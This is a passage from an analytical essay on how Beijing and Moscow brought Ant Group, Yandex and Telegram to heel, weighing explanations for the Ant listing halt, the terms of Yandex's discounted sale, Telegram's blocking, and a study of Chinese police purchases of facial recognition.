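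But a technical demand can serve a political purpose, and concern about risk does not explain the date of the halt. Ant had disclosed that it kept only 2 per cent of its loans, and the securities regulator approved the listing anyway. The central bank and the banking regulator, which had more reason to worry about lending, could have objected then or published their draft rules a month earlier. The agencies may have failed to coordinate, but that would not explain why they acted together within nine days of the speech, after letting the offering reach its final week.

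Ma's speech is the obvious explanation for the halt. Elegant and Chandler cite a Reuters report that it angered several senior regulatory officials and prompted new investigations of Ant, which ended in the suspension. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Axios that such a late and dramatic move "had to be a political decision". The analyst Anne Stevenson-Yang thought that regulators were putting Ma in his place and warning anyone who might challenge the big state-owned banks.

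The case of Lufax, a Chinese online lending and investment company, gives this view some support. Lufax began trading in the United States the week before Ant's planned debut, when the same draft rules must have been close to publication, and nobody stopped it. Its shares fell 10 per cent after Ant's listing was halted. But Lufax was much less prominent than Ant and was listing abroad, where the Shanghai exchange had no authority, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

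A third explanation, which rests on unnamed sources, is that Beijing objected to who would profit from the listing. The Wall Street Journal, citing more than a dozen officials and government advisers, reported in February 2021 that an official investigation before the halt had found politically connected investors behind layers of companies that held stakes in Ant. One was a private equity firm co-founded by a grandson of Jiang Zemin, a former Chinese leader. The newspaper described some of the investors as linked to families that could challenge Xi. A listing would have made these people much richer. But if their stakes had been the main problem, regulators would presumably have tried to remove these investors afterwards, and neither of the published lists of demands mentions them. Officials may have wanted to keep an embarrassing subject quiet. The story may also have circulated because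 it made the halt look like an attack on privilege.

The restructuring looks mainly like regulation, since Ant's lending model needed fixing no matter who ran the company, but the halt was probably political discipline. If Ant's founder had praised the regulators on 24 October, the company might still have faced the 30 per cent rule, but more likely before the offering opened or after the shares began trading. The suspicion about shareholders may have added to the leadership's anger, but it has the weakest evidence of the three explanations.

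### Xi's part in the decision

The public record connects Xi to the wider campaign, but not to the halt. In December 2020 the regulators said their demands on Ant carried out decisions by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, which Xi heads. The Politburo had called for action against monopolies and "disorderly capital expansion". It made those decisions after the suspension, so they show that Xi backed the crackdown once it had begun.

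The claim that Xi personally stopped the listing comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 12 November 2020, which cited Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter. No official has confirmed it publicly. The claim is plausible, partly because the halt damaged one of Xi's own projects. The STAR Market had opened the year before at his request, according to Axios, and Ant would have been its most prominent company. The exchange probably would not have given up that listing on its own authority, nor would regulators have blocked it only out of wounded pride. This suggests that the halt needed Xi's approval, but subordinates may have proposed it.

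### Long laxity, then sudden severity

*High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's book on how China governs its technology companies, helps explain why agencies that had tolerated Ant for years turned on it so fast. Zhang describes a hierarchy of top leaders, regulators and firms, in which the leaders set the direction but have limited information about what is happening below. While the leaders want growth and innovation, an agency has little to gain from confronting a celebrated company, so problems build up. When something alarms the leaders and they signal that they want action, agencies compete to show their loyalty and use powers they had left idle. This enforcement frightens investors and slows the economy, until the leaders signal that the agencies should ease off.

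Ant's case follows this course closely. The securities regulator approved the listing on 18 October 2020 and helped summon Ma fifteen days later. By Christmas the competition regulator had announced its case against Alibaba, and two days after that announcement the financial regulators presented their demands to Ant. In July 2023 they said that most of the problems were solved and that they were returning to "normalised supervision". On Zhang's account, financial risk and anger at a critic can both explain the halt. Regulators had had grounds to act on the risk for years, but may have had permission to do so only after Ma's speech.

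Her model explains the course of a crackdown better than it predicts when one will start. Regulators in democracies also tend to be lax during a boom and strict after a crash, but Ant had not failed, and no wave of defaults had hit its partner banks. If her model is right, a Chinese firm can learn little about its safety from having been left alone by regulators.

### The five questions

Ant wrote its own restructuring plan, but regulators guided the work and set the demands it had to meet. Ant probably had no real power to refuse, though it never openly tried, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. Ma's speech was the closest thing to resistance, and he gave it before receiving any order. Leaving China was not a practical defence either, because Ant earned 95.6 per cent of its revenue on the mainland in the first half of 2020 and could not take its users or financial licences abroad.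 Durov, by contrast, had been able to leave Russia with his engineers and start again.

Ma lost control of Ant and much of the value of his stake, but he kept his freedom, most of his wealth and an interest in the company, and he later returned to official favour. The company kept Alipay and its billion users, which have since paid for Ant's expansion into AI. Ant spent nearly 80 billion yuan on technology between 2023 and 2025, according to Caijing.

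Beijing gave up a record listing that would have shown that a Chinese company could raise that much money without listing in New York. Private investors bore most of the immediate financial cost. Alibaba's market value fell from $840 billion to about $753 billion within days, while the state later collected the fines. The damage to business confidence was harder to measure, and the government later softened its treatment of private companies.

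The effects have lasted six years, even though the formal restructuring is over. In October 2025 Ant was preparing to apply for a Hong Kong licence to issue a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the value of an ordinary currency. According to Shi Weijun, a directive from Beijing stopped the work within days. Ant was not among the companies that received the first licences the following spring.

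## How did Yandex's Russian business pass to owners the Kremlin accepted?

The Russian state tightened its hold on Yandex over fifteen years, whereas Beijing restructured Ant in about three. For most of that time Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, negotiated each step and kept his job. Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and ride-hailing service. Until 2024 it belonged to a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., which had many foreign shareholders. In July of that year the parent finished selling the Russian business, which brought in more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue, to a consortium of Russian investors for about half its appraised value.

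### A veto sold for one euro

In early 2008 Yandex was preparing to list its shares in the United States. According to Mironenko's *Yandex*, officials told the founders that Yandex was a good company with the wrong shareholders, meaning Western ones. That summer Alisher Usmanov, the tycoon who later took over VKontakte, bid for a large stake, but Yandex's shareholders turned him down. After Russia's war with Georgia in August, Vladislav Surkov of the Kremlin visited the company's offices to ask about its news service.

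Yandex responded in September 2009 by issuing a golden share to Sberbank, the state-controlled savings bank, for €1. The share let the bank veto any holding above 25 per cent but gave it no board seat and no say in operations, according to Yandex (2009). The company had looked for a government-controlled holder with no conflicts of interest in the internet or the media. The veto could stop a foreign buyer such as Google, which had tried to acquire Yandex in 2003, but it could also stop Usmanov. Stanovaya (2019), in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile*, writes that Yandex had to sell the share to protect itself from him. Even so, Yandex conceded little. It listed on Nasdaq in 2011, and Volozh went on running it.

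The Kremlin had more success with Yandex's news service, which originally drew on 6,000 sources and showed its most-read stories on the company's homepage. Reiter (2022) reports in *Toxic assets*, an investigation for the news site Meduza, that in 2008 Surkov wanted the homepage to carry only Kremlin-approved sources. He also wanted access to its controls "in the event of war". Managers talked him out of both requests. In 2015 another official asked for a list of three to five approved sources, and Yandex negotiated an increase to fifteen. An employee who helped compile the list said that some of the fifteen were not among the twenty most-cited outlets and were included because officials liked them.

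Yandex began using the list in 2016, when the law on news aggregators arrived. The law limited Yandex to outlets registered in Russia, but it did not require the list. Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy were registered and widely cited, but neither appeared among the top stories. Yandex told Reiter that an algorithm chose the headlines from registered media. But several former employees described the list independently, so it probably existed.

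### The bill and the foundation

In October 2018 Sberbank offered to buy up to 30 per cent of Yandex. Two sources told Mironenko's news outlet, The Bell, that the bank presented the offer as protection from influential people who were interested in the company. No deal followed. In July 2019 a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, introduced a bill to cap foreign ownership of "significant" internet companies at 20 per cent, which would have made Yandex's ownership structure illegal.

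The government was divided over the bill to limit foreign ownership. A deputy prime minister called it "destructive", and Yandex's shares rose, according to Reuters' *Russia to Rework Draft Law on Limiting Foreign Ownership* (2019). In Stanovaya's account, officials linked to the security services wanted Yandex under firmer control. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, and Alexei Kudrin, a former deputy prime minister close to Putin, argued that the company should stay private. Sergei Kiriyenko of the presidential administration mediated, and Putin personally approved the compromise.

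Under the compromise, Sberbank's golden share went to a new Public Interest Foundation, which had much wider powers than the bank:

- It could veto any holding of 10 per cent or more, where Sberbank's limit had been 25.
- Transfers of important intellectual property, changes to the protection of Russian users' data and partnerships with foreign governments all needed its approval.
- It nominated two of Yandex's twelve directors.
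- In exceptional cases, such as a threat to national security, it could temporarily replace the head of Yandex. Meduza's *So we aren’t shaken* (2019) attributes this detail to the news outlet RBC.

Yandex held three of the eleven seats on the foundation's board. Five universities and three non-governmental organisations held the others, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*. The presidential administration would reportedly select the academics. Gorelkin withdrew his bill within hours of the announcement, and Yandex's shares rose nearly 5 per cent in Moscow.

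Investors evidently thought the company had escaped something worse, and they were right. But the bill had worked as a threat without becoming law. Stanovaya reports that Yandex's negotiators were euphoric, though they admitted that their victory could be reversed. She thought the compromise was unlikely to survive another attack.

### Giving up the news

In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, an average of 14 million people a day read Yandex's news service, up from 8.9 million in January. Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the service, publicly called Yandex "a key element in covering up the war". Employees asked their managers to take the news off the homepage. The chief executive, Elena Bunina, answered that this would win the company ten minutes of glory, after which nothing would have changed except that Yandex would be gone. Other managers told Reiter that they feared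 nationalisation, and a source close to the presidential administration confirmed that it was possible.

So in April Yandex announced that it would instead transfer News and Zen, its blogging platform, to VK, by then run by Kiriyenko's son. In exchange, Yandex received VK's food-delivery business, Delivery Club, in a cash-free swap completed in September, according to Interfax's *Yandex and VK complete asset exchange* (2022).

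One Yandex manager said the company was "gladly forced" to make this sale, which is probably about right. Yandex's press office told Reiter that talks had begun in late 2021, before the war, though sources close to both companies denied it. The swap made commercial sense because Yandex already had a large delivery business, and the news service had become a liability abroad as well as at home. When the European Union (EU) put Yandex's deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, on its sanctions list, it cited Gershenzon's accusation. But Yandex could not safely have closed the service or put independent reporting at the top of it, so its managers could only choose to stop running it.

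### The search for an acceptable buyer

The war also made it very hard for a Dutch company to own Yandex. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares on 28 February 2022. Volozh resigned in June, after the EU sanctioned him too. Russia restricted payments to owners in "unfriendly" states, its term for countries that had imposed sanctions on it, including the Netherlands. Volozh was living in Israel and wanted to sell the Russian business while keeping some of the newer international projects.

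Kudrin joined Yandex as an adviser after settling its future with Putin at a private meeting in late 2022, according to The Bell's *Kudrin leaves public office to take top role at new look Yandex*. His task was to find investors and get the Kremlin's approval for them. In May 2023 Putin reportedly agreed to the sale of a majority stake to three sanctioned billionaires and the state-owned bank VTB, but the sale never happened (The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Off on Sanctioned Tycoons’ Shared Yandex Stake* (2023)). Yandex's board turned down three buyers because of the sanctions risk, and in June Kiriyenko suggested three more, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Giant Yandex Seeks New ‘Middlemen’ Buyers for Kremlin Handover* (2023). One was Ivan Tavrin, who had bought Pavel Durov's shares in VKontakte a decade earlier.

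These accounts rely on anonymous sources in The Bell and Meduza, but the state's formal power over the sale is better documented. Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024) explains that a government commission had to approve the deal unanimously. One of the commission's four members came from the presidential administration. The central bank and the competition regulator also had to consent. Putin had to consent too, because the group included a bank on a protected list. The Public Interest Foundation also had a veto, dating from 2019.

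The parties signed the sale agreement on 4 February 2024. The buyer was an investment fund held by senior managers of the Russian business (35 per cent), the venture investor Alexander Chachava (25 per cent), a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil (15 per cent), the financier Pavel Prass (15 per cent) and the former Gazprom manager Alexander Ryazanov (10 per cent). None of them was under Western blocking sanctions. Yandex N.V.'s shareholders approved the sale in March, and it closed in two stages, in May and July.

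### Half of what?

An owner from an unfriendly state could sell only at a discount of at least 50 per cent. The agreed price was 475 billion roubles, or about $5.2 billion. News reports usually compare this with the group's average market value over the three months to January 2024, which was 918 billion roubles. By that measure the discount was 48.3 per cent, which seems to break the rule.

The 918 billion rubles was the stock-market value of the whole Dutch parent, including the international businesses it was keeping. The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Strikes $5.2Bln Deal With Russian Investors* (2024) mistakenly treats it as the "fair value" from which the discount was taken. According to *Russian countermeasures*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the official discount applied to an appraiser's valuation of the business for sale. For the price of 475 billion rubles to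 be at most half of that valuation, the valuation must have been at least 950 billion.

| Value | Roubles | Dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value in 2021 | – | nearly $30 billion | Whole group |
| Average market value, three months to January 2024 | 918 billion | $10.2 billion | Whole group |
| Lowest appraisal consistent with the discount | 950 billion | $10.4 billion | Businesses for sale |
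| Agreed price | 475 billion | $5.2 billion | Businesses for sale |

So the appraiser valued most of the group more highly than investors valued all of it, most likely because the share price already reflected the prospect of a cheap sale. Investors from unfriendly states also couldn't trade in Moscow, which left fewer potential buyers for the shares.

The group's value fell by almost $20 billion between 2021 and early 2024, which was more than the further $5 billion or so lost to the half-price rule. The two losses partly overlap, because investors had known about the rule for more than a year.

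Yandex N.V. received $2.8 billion in cash, paid in Chinese yuan outside Russia, and 162.5 million of its own shares, according to its *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). At completion, the company valued the deal at about $5.4 billion, which implies roughly $16 for each share. The buyers had collected many of these shares from investors on the Russian exchanges, offering either cash or shares in the new Russian company (Reuters' *Investors bid to exchange nearly all eligible Yandex NV shares* (2024)).

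When a company takes back its own shares, it gains nothing it can spend, but each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. Yandex N.V. went from about 361 million shares to 199 million, so a shareholder with 1 per cent ended up with about 1.8 per cent of a much smaller company.

### Was the sale forced?

The terms of the sale were forced on the group more than the decision to sell was. Volozh wanted to leave Russia. The foreign shareholders could not trade their shares on Nasdaq, and Western banks, auditors and law firms were refusing to deal with the group even when sanctions allowed it. The board considered several alternatives, including moving the company to Russia, selling only a controlling stake and carrying on as before, but concluded that none would work. Some of the pressure to sell came from Moscow, but much of it came from Western governments and companies responding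 to the war.

Refusing to sell would have been risky, though. An April 2023 decree let the Russian state take over foreign-owned companies. That July, the state seized the brewer Carlsberg's Russian subsidiary, which Carlsberg had already signed an agreement to sell. Yandex N.V. warned its shareholders that something similar could happen if the deal failed. They therefore had to choose between accepting half the appraised value and risking getting nothing.

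The state set the maximum price and could reject any buyer, but it did not control every part of the sale. The buyers Putin had reportedly approved in May 2023 never openly bought the company, because Yandex's board would not risk breaking Western sanctions. The sellers also did better than the commission's guidelines suggested. Sellers usually had to accept payment into blocked Russian accounts or wait before moving the money abroad, but Yandex N.V. received its cash outside Russia.

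The discount was expropriation but not political discipline, because it applied to every owner from a state Russia deemed unfriendly, including those who had never criticised the Kremlin.

The treatment of Yandex's technology looks more personal. According to Mironenko, an early version of the deal gave the Dutch company a broad licence to develop self-driving vehicles and cloud services. After Volozh publicly condemned the war in the summer of 2023, only temporary licences were discussed, and under the final agreement they expired in 2024. This may have been punishment for his statement, but any buyer of the Russian business would also have had a commercial reason to withhold its technology from a company run by Yandex's founder.

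Without the war, the security services would probably have kept demanding more control, as they had since 2008. But a complete sale at half price is hard to imagine, because the rule that required the discount was a response to sanctions.

### What Volozh took with him

The Dutch company kept about 1,300 of the group's more than 26,000 employees and four young businesses, in AI cloud computing, data for training AI, self-driving vehicles and technology education. For five years it could not hire Russian Yandex's staff or compete with its main businesses anywhere in the world. The EU lifted its sanctions on Volozh in March 2024, and he returned to run the company, which took the name Nebius.

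Hardly anyone thought Yandex's former parent company was worth much after the sale. In July 2024 it proposed to buy back shares for no more than $10.50 each, according to Reuters. At that price the whole company would have been worth about $2.1 billion, less than the cash it had just received. That valuation is based on the company's own maximum offer rather than a market price, because Nasdaq had not yet let the shares trade again.

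Then demand for AI computing soared. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, held 9.3 per cent of Nebius by July 2026, and the share price had risen three and a half times in a year, according to Lenta.ru (2026). In August the investment bank Goldman Sachs held 9.1 per cent, worth $4.4 billion, according to CNews' *Goldman Sachs скупил акции создателя «Яндекса» на $4,4 миллиарда* (2026). That implies Nebius was worth about $48 billion, well above the peak value of the whole of Yandex. Shareholders from 2024 did not receive all of the gain, because Nebius had told them it would need to raise new capital.

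Unlike Durov, Volozh was lucky enough to keep a data centre as well as engineers. The data centre was already in Finland, and at the end of 2023 it housed 2,800 graphics processors of the kind used for AI and had room for up to 15,000.

### Who controls Russian Yandex?

No shareholder owns a majority of Yandex. The managers' 35 per cent share of the buyers' fund was equivalent to about 23 per cent of the company at the end of 2024. Yandex (2025) reports that the managers held 16.3 per cent directly after the fund passed its shares to its members in July 2025, and that they still ran the company and kept special shareholder rights. Just under 30 per cent of the shares trade freely.

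The other large owners keep changing. Vladimir Potanin, a metals billionaire under Western sanctions, was reportedly a lead negotiator in the sale but did not appear among the buyers. In May 2025, as a one-year ban on resale expired, one of his companies acquired the firm through which Ryazanov had invested. Reuters reported that Potanin ended up with 9.95 per cent of Yandex. In November 2026, a 6.51 per cent stake belonging to Alexander Kalin, a former brokerage head, passed to two little-known people through a chain of companies, according to Kommersant.

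That month the EU sanctioned Chachava, whose stake had grown to as much as 19.69 per cent, and he left the board. According to CNews, one of the EU's reasons was that Yandex provides substantial income to the Russian government. Yandex said its managers would continue to work as usual.

The Bell's *Yandex gets a new set of owners* argued in February 2024 that the named buyers were a front for others, including Putin's friend Yuri Kovalchuk. Potanin's purchase makes it more believable that they were a front for someone, although they had assured the seller that they were investing for themselves and had no agreement to resell. The evidence about Kovalchuk is weaker, consisting mainly of unnamed sources and Prass's long association with him, and neither proves that Prass held shares for him.

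The Kremlin may not need a hidden owner to control the Russian company. The Public Interest Foundation kept its golden share in the company after the sale, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. Managers who live in Russia run the business day to day and can't appeal to a foreign board. It is hard to see how they could defy the state on anything important.

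### The five questions

Yandex helped write the terms in 2009 and 2019. By 2024 the state had set the maximum price, and the seller negotiated the rest. The company rejected particular buyers, but its managers did not believe they could refuse to show approved news or safely keep the Russian business.

Volozh lost the company he had spent more than twenty years building, but he kept his freedom and a business that turned out to be very valuable. Other foreign shareholders who stayed with the Dutch company could share in that recovery, unlike those who had sold in despair.

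The consortium paid for Yandex, partly with money borrowed in Russia, so the state did not pay for it directly. Russia lost experienced people, however. Bunina left for Israel and said she could not live in a country at war with its neighbours, and many of Nebius's first employees had moved from Russia after the invasion. The Russian business still makes money and paid its shareholders about 60.5 billion roubles in a year, according to Yandex's *Annual Report 2025*. But it is more exposed to the war than Nebius. In October 2026 it withdrew its financial forecast for the year after Ukrainian drones struck its data centres, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

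Foreign control has not returned since the sale. The earlier settlements were less durable. The golden share satisfied the Kremlin for about ten years, and the foundation that replaced it was little more than two years old when the war began.

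## Did the firms keep any hold over their rulers?

Pavel Durov, Jack Ma and Arkady Volozh all lost control of the companies they had built, and the rulers of Russia and China got most of what they wanted. But disciplining the firms also hurt the rulers, and Beijing later became friendlier to private business. Durov built a second company that Moscow spent years failing to block. Other technology firms have prospered by helping an autocracy police its citizens. The outcomes were therefore mixed, although few of these facts show a firm forcing a ruler to act against his will.

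### The price of China's campaign

The campaign that began with Ant in November 2020 lasted until about 2022. Its cost is hard to measure because the Chinese economy had other troubles at the time. A property slump began in 2021, when the developer Evergrande ran short of money, and pandemic controls shut down Shanghai for about two months in 2022.

One way to avoid this problem is to look at share prices over a few days, when neither the pandemic nor the property market changed much. Alibaba's market value fell by $87 billion, or about 10 per cent, in the days after the halt to Ant's listing. That was roughly thirty times the fine Alibaba later paid.

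The $87 billion fall in Alibaba's market value is a raw figure. An event study would first subtract the change predicted by the movement of the whole market. Much of the fall also reflects Ant's own loss, because Alibaba owned a third of Ant, a stake worth about $105 billion at the valuation expected before the halt. If investors decided that Ant was worth only half as much, that alone would have taken more than $50 billion off Alibaba's value. The remaining $35 billion or so would then reflect the danger they saw to Alibaba itself.

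Ant's estimated value fell by about 1.5 trillion yuan between 2020 and 2023, but the property slump and the pandemic may have caused part of the drop. Some of the drop was also not a loss to China as a whole, because part of Ant's profit had come from leaving banks with the risk on its loans.

The number of start-ups founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to IT Juzi data reported by the Financial Times in 2024. This drop is a poor measure of the campaign's effect because the comparison starts two years before the campaign and includes every other shock since. Such databases also tend to miss young companies until they raise money, which makes recent years look worse than they were.

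A better estimate would compare companies in the industries regulators targeted with similar Chinese companies in other industries, since both groups faced the same lockdowns and property slump. But if the campaign frightened entrepreneurs in every industry, the comparison group would have suffered too, and the estimate would be too low.

The campaign clearly destroyed a lot of wealth, though no single estimate of the total is very reliable. Most of that wealth belonged to shareholders. Xi Jinping would have felt the loss only indirectly, through slower growth, fewer jobs and less tax revenue, so such losses restrain a ruler slowly, if at all.

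### Did Beijing soften because it had to?

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Ma was in the audience, but state media did not list him among the speakers, who included the founders of Huawei and Xiaomi. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended. Four weeks earlier DeepSeek had released R1, which, according to Singh and Reuel, performed about as well as OpenAI's best model at a fraction of the cost. American technology shares fell sharply in response.

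That April China's legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. It promises private companies equal access to markets and better protection of their property, and it forbids officials to abuse their enforcement powers. It also requires private businesses and the people who run them to support the leadership of the Communist Party. A company might use the law against a town that seizes its money, but it could hardly use it against Xi.

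Enforcement then picked up again. *'Not a crackdown'* (Chen, 2026) reported that by June 2026 agencies were summoning company representatives, opening prominent investigations and publicly naming offenders. Regulators made at least four announcements on a single Thursday. The title quotes Zhu Tian, an economist at a Shanghai business school rather than an official, who added that fresh worries were understandable because memories of 2021 had never faded. Analysts told Chen that the aim was to defend market order and that state-owned firms faced the same treatment as private ones. If that is right, most of this is ordinary regulation. It still unsettled investors, who evidently did not think the new law had ruled out another campaign.

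The softening may have been a concession to business. Companies have some power over a government even if they never defy it or organise, because when enough owners become nervous, they invest less and hire fewer people, and the government has to deal with the results. This fits the cycle Angela Huyue Zhang describes, in which China's leaders ease off once enforcement has hurt the economy. Beijing also needed private companies for its technological contest with the United States, and DeepSeek had just shown what one of them could do.

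This power protects business in general much better than it protects any particular owner. Ma got a seat at the meeting, but he did not get back his votes in Ant, which was still unlisted eighteen months later. The new law also did not prevent Beijing from stopping Ant's stablecoin plans in October 2025. If firms had won better treatment by bargaining, they should have gained something Beijing could not easily take back, and there is little sign that they did. More likely, Xi relaxed his controls because they were hurting the economy, and he kept the means to restore them.

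### Telegram, beyond the state's reach

Durov's second company, Telegram, is the strongest case for the power of exit. It is a messaging app that also lets people publish to large audiences through channels. Durov had depended on other shareholders at VKontakte, but he owns Telegram and runs it from abroad, so Moscow had no co-owner to pressure and no Russian head office to search.

A 2016 Russian law required internet companies to hand over encryption keys, which would let the security services read messages. Telegram refused, and in 2018 Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, obtained a court ruling to block the app, according to *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*. The regulator told network operators to block the internet addresses Telegram used. Telegram moved to new addresses, many on cloud services run by Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor then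 blocked millions of those addresses, which broke unrelated websites and shops while most Telegram users stayed connected.

The regulator gave up its ban on Telegram in June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to help fight terrorism and extremism. That explanation let it retreat without admitting failure. By then government bodies were publishing coronavirus information on the app, and Telegram had not publicly agreed to hand over any encryption keys. This is the clearest case, among these founders' disputes with their governments, of a firm resisting an order and getting its way.

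Russia's dependence on Telegram grew after the invasion of Ukraine. The authorities blocked Instagram and independent news sites but at first left other platforms alone. In *The Kremlin’s new attack on free speech will backfire*, exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) described Telegram as deeply embedded in the country's digital, economic and military life. He opposes the Kremlin, but some of its supporters have made much the same point. In July 2026 several members of the Russian parliament proposed unblocking Telegram because people near the front were having trouble communicating and receiving warnings of attacks, according to the Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda.

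### The second attempt

In August 2025 the authorities blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, saying criminals used them to commit fraud and recruit Russians for sabotage. The next month VK's messaging app, Max, became compulsory on new phones. Early in 2026 Roskomnadzor confirmed "gradual restrictions" on Telegram, and Russian media reported that a full block would follow in April. Khodorkovsky wrote on 1 April that he expected an effective ban without a formal announcement.

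The state may have tried again after failing once partly because oversight of the internet had changed. According to the Russia-focused journal Riddle, Putin had moved it to the Second Service of the FSB, the branch that deals with political opposition and terrorism. The likely trigger, in Riddle's assessment, was the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024, which killed more than 150 people. State media emphasised that the organisers and attackers had communicated through Telegram.

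The censors' technology had also improved. In 2018 Roskomnadzor had to block whole ranges of addresses, and the damage to other services made the ban hard to sustain, which partly protected Telegram. *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the regulator can now filter out individual connections without cutting off the infrastructure they run on.

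The new block still hurt the government politically. In spring 2026 the state-controlled pollster VTsIOM put Putin's approval at 70.1 per cent and disapproval at 19 per cent, according to Russia.Post. An anonymous columnist in The Moscow Times noted that this was his lowest approval since the invasion began, and that New People, a tame party that opposed the block, had risen to second place in the polls. The war and the economy may also have hurt his ratings, and people in a repressive state do not always tell pollsters the truth. But the Carnegie Endowment also thought that the restrictions had come too quickly for people to adapt and were disrupting daily life.

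Organisers filed at least 30 applications to hold protests, and the authorities rejected them all. People demonstrated without permission in several cities. Some of the regime's supporters also complained. Konstantin Malofeev, the billionaire founder of the nationalist channel Tsargrad, froze his own channel on Max and called for Telegram's return. He said attacks and sabotage had not become rarer without Telegram, according to Bloknot's *Миллиардер Малофеев заморозил канал в Max и призвал вернуть Telegram* (2026).

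The government arrested protest organisers but delayed two further measures. It put off until autumn a charge for "foreign" internet traffic that would have made virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is connecting to, more expensive. It postponed a compulsory phone register indefinitely, according to InternetUA's summary of an article by Mikhail Komin of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a research institute in Washington.

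The register targeted people who carry two phones. Komin's article for CEPA describes Russians who keep Max and state services on one phone and use a VPN on the other. An interior designer in Moscow told The Straits Times, in *Two phones and an app* (2026), that she switches her VPN on to reach friends on WhatsApp and off to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website blocks VPN users.

Public anger slowed the state's next steps but did not restore Telegram. The Polish research centre OSW saw little prospect of the restrictions easing, because Putin and the security services believe that cutting Russians off from independent information guarantees the regime's safety.

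### Who is winning?

Estimates of Telegram's audience conflict. The first row below comes from the analytics company Digital Budget, as reported in CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). The next two come from CloudBuying, as reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026). The last comes from the research firm Mediascope, as quoted in Proskura's *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (2026).

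| What the company counted | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram's monthly users on Android | 91 million | 114 million (September) |
| Telegram's monthly users | 90.8 million | 75.7 million (reported in August) |
| Share of people aged 12 and over using Telegram daily | 55.3% | 28.7% (reported in August) |
| Max's monthly users | – | 86.2 million (June) |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, though they cover slightly different months and the spread of second phones may have inflated the Android count. The fall in daily use is probably the most informative number, and it suggests that many Russians still open Telegram now and then but no longer rely on it. Max had more than 90 million daily users by October, according to Vedomosti's *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей* (2026).

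Some of these users did not choose Max freely, and businesses still advertise on its rival, Telegram. They placed over 1.13 million labelled advertisements a month there, slightly more than a year earlier, even as Telegram's measured audience shrank. App stores removed Max in the summer of 2026 after Western sanctions, and its removal prompted the members of parliament to suggest bringing Telegram back.

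By late November the block was getting tighter. Antipov reported that the relay servers people used to reach Telegram now lasted only minutes before the regulator found them.

In July the FSB also charged Durov with aiding terrorism and put him on an international wanted list, according to CBS News' *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism, seeks his arrest*. Telegram called the charge a pretext, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Russia charges Telegram’s Durov with aiding terrorism*, and its official account posted a picture of him making an obscene gesture, a response few people still in Russia could safely give the FSB.

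Leaving Russia has worked very well for Durov but less well for his Russian users. It saved his company and kept him out of a Russian prison, but it could not guarantee access to a market that Moscow was willing to damage. Other governments could still reach him, and French police arrested him in August 2024 over alleged crimes on Telegram. The Kremlin hesitated in 2026 because so many Russians, including soldiers and officials, depended on the app. A firm that leaves without such a following would have less protection.

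### When police contracts help both sides

Conflict is only part of the relationship between autocrats and technology firms. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies Chinese facial-recognition companies, many of which sell their software to the police. It tests whether the software helps the government suppress unrest, and whether these sales make the companies more innovative.

The economists combined three sets of records. They found 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in news reports. A finance ministry database held nearly three million government contracts, of which 28,023 were purchases from facial-recognition firms by police and other public security bodies. Software registrations showed what each firm had developed. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system covering at least 30 million people.

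The economists found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the next quarter. Unrest might not be the cause if, say, fast-growing cities have both more protests and bigger police budgets. So they also looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people protest but is not itself an obvious reason for police to buy software. The result was much the same.

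Showing that the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. The economists instead compared how different places responded to weather that usually brings people out. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already built up more facial-recognition capacity. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that policing made the difference rather than general prosperity.

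The firms gained as well. The economists called a police contract politically motivated if it came from an area with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some were commercial products unrelated to the police. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. One probable reason is that police work gives a company income and large amounts of data that it can use to train other products. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer.

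The evidence is good, but it has limits. The economists could not observe why a police department bought anything, so they labelled purchases "politically motivated" based on timing. The number of software products is a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as small inventions. The contract records also end in 2019, the year before the campaign against Ant, so the study cannot show whether useful firms were safer once Beijing cracked down on the industry.

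The study raises the possibility that an autocrat who will keep needing AI for political control may find it easier to commit to protecting the property of those who make it. But it counted 7,837 facial-recognition firms, of which only 1,095 had won a public security contract. Police who can choose among so many suppliers need the industry much more than they need any one company. In David Kang's terms, a coherent state faces dispersed businesses, which can profit greatly without gaining any power to refuse its demands.

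### Is it a zero-sum contest?

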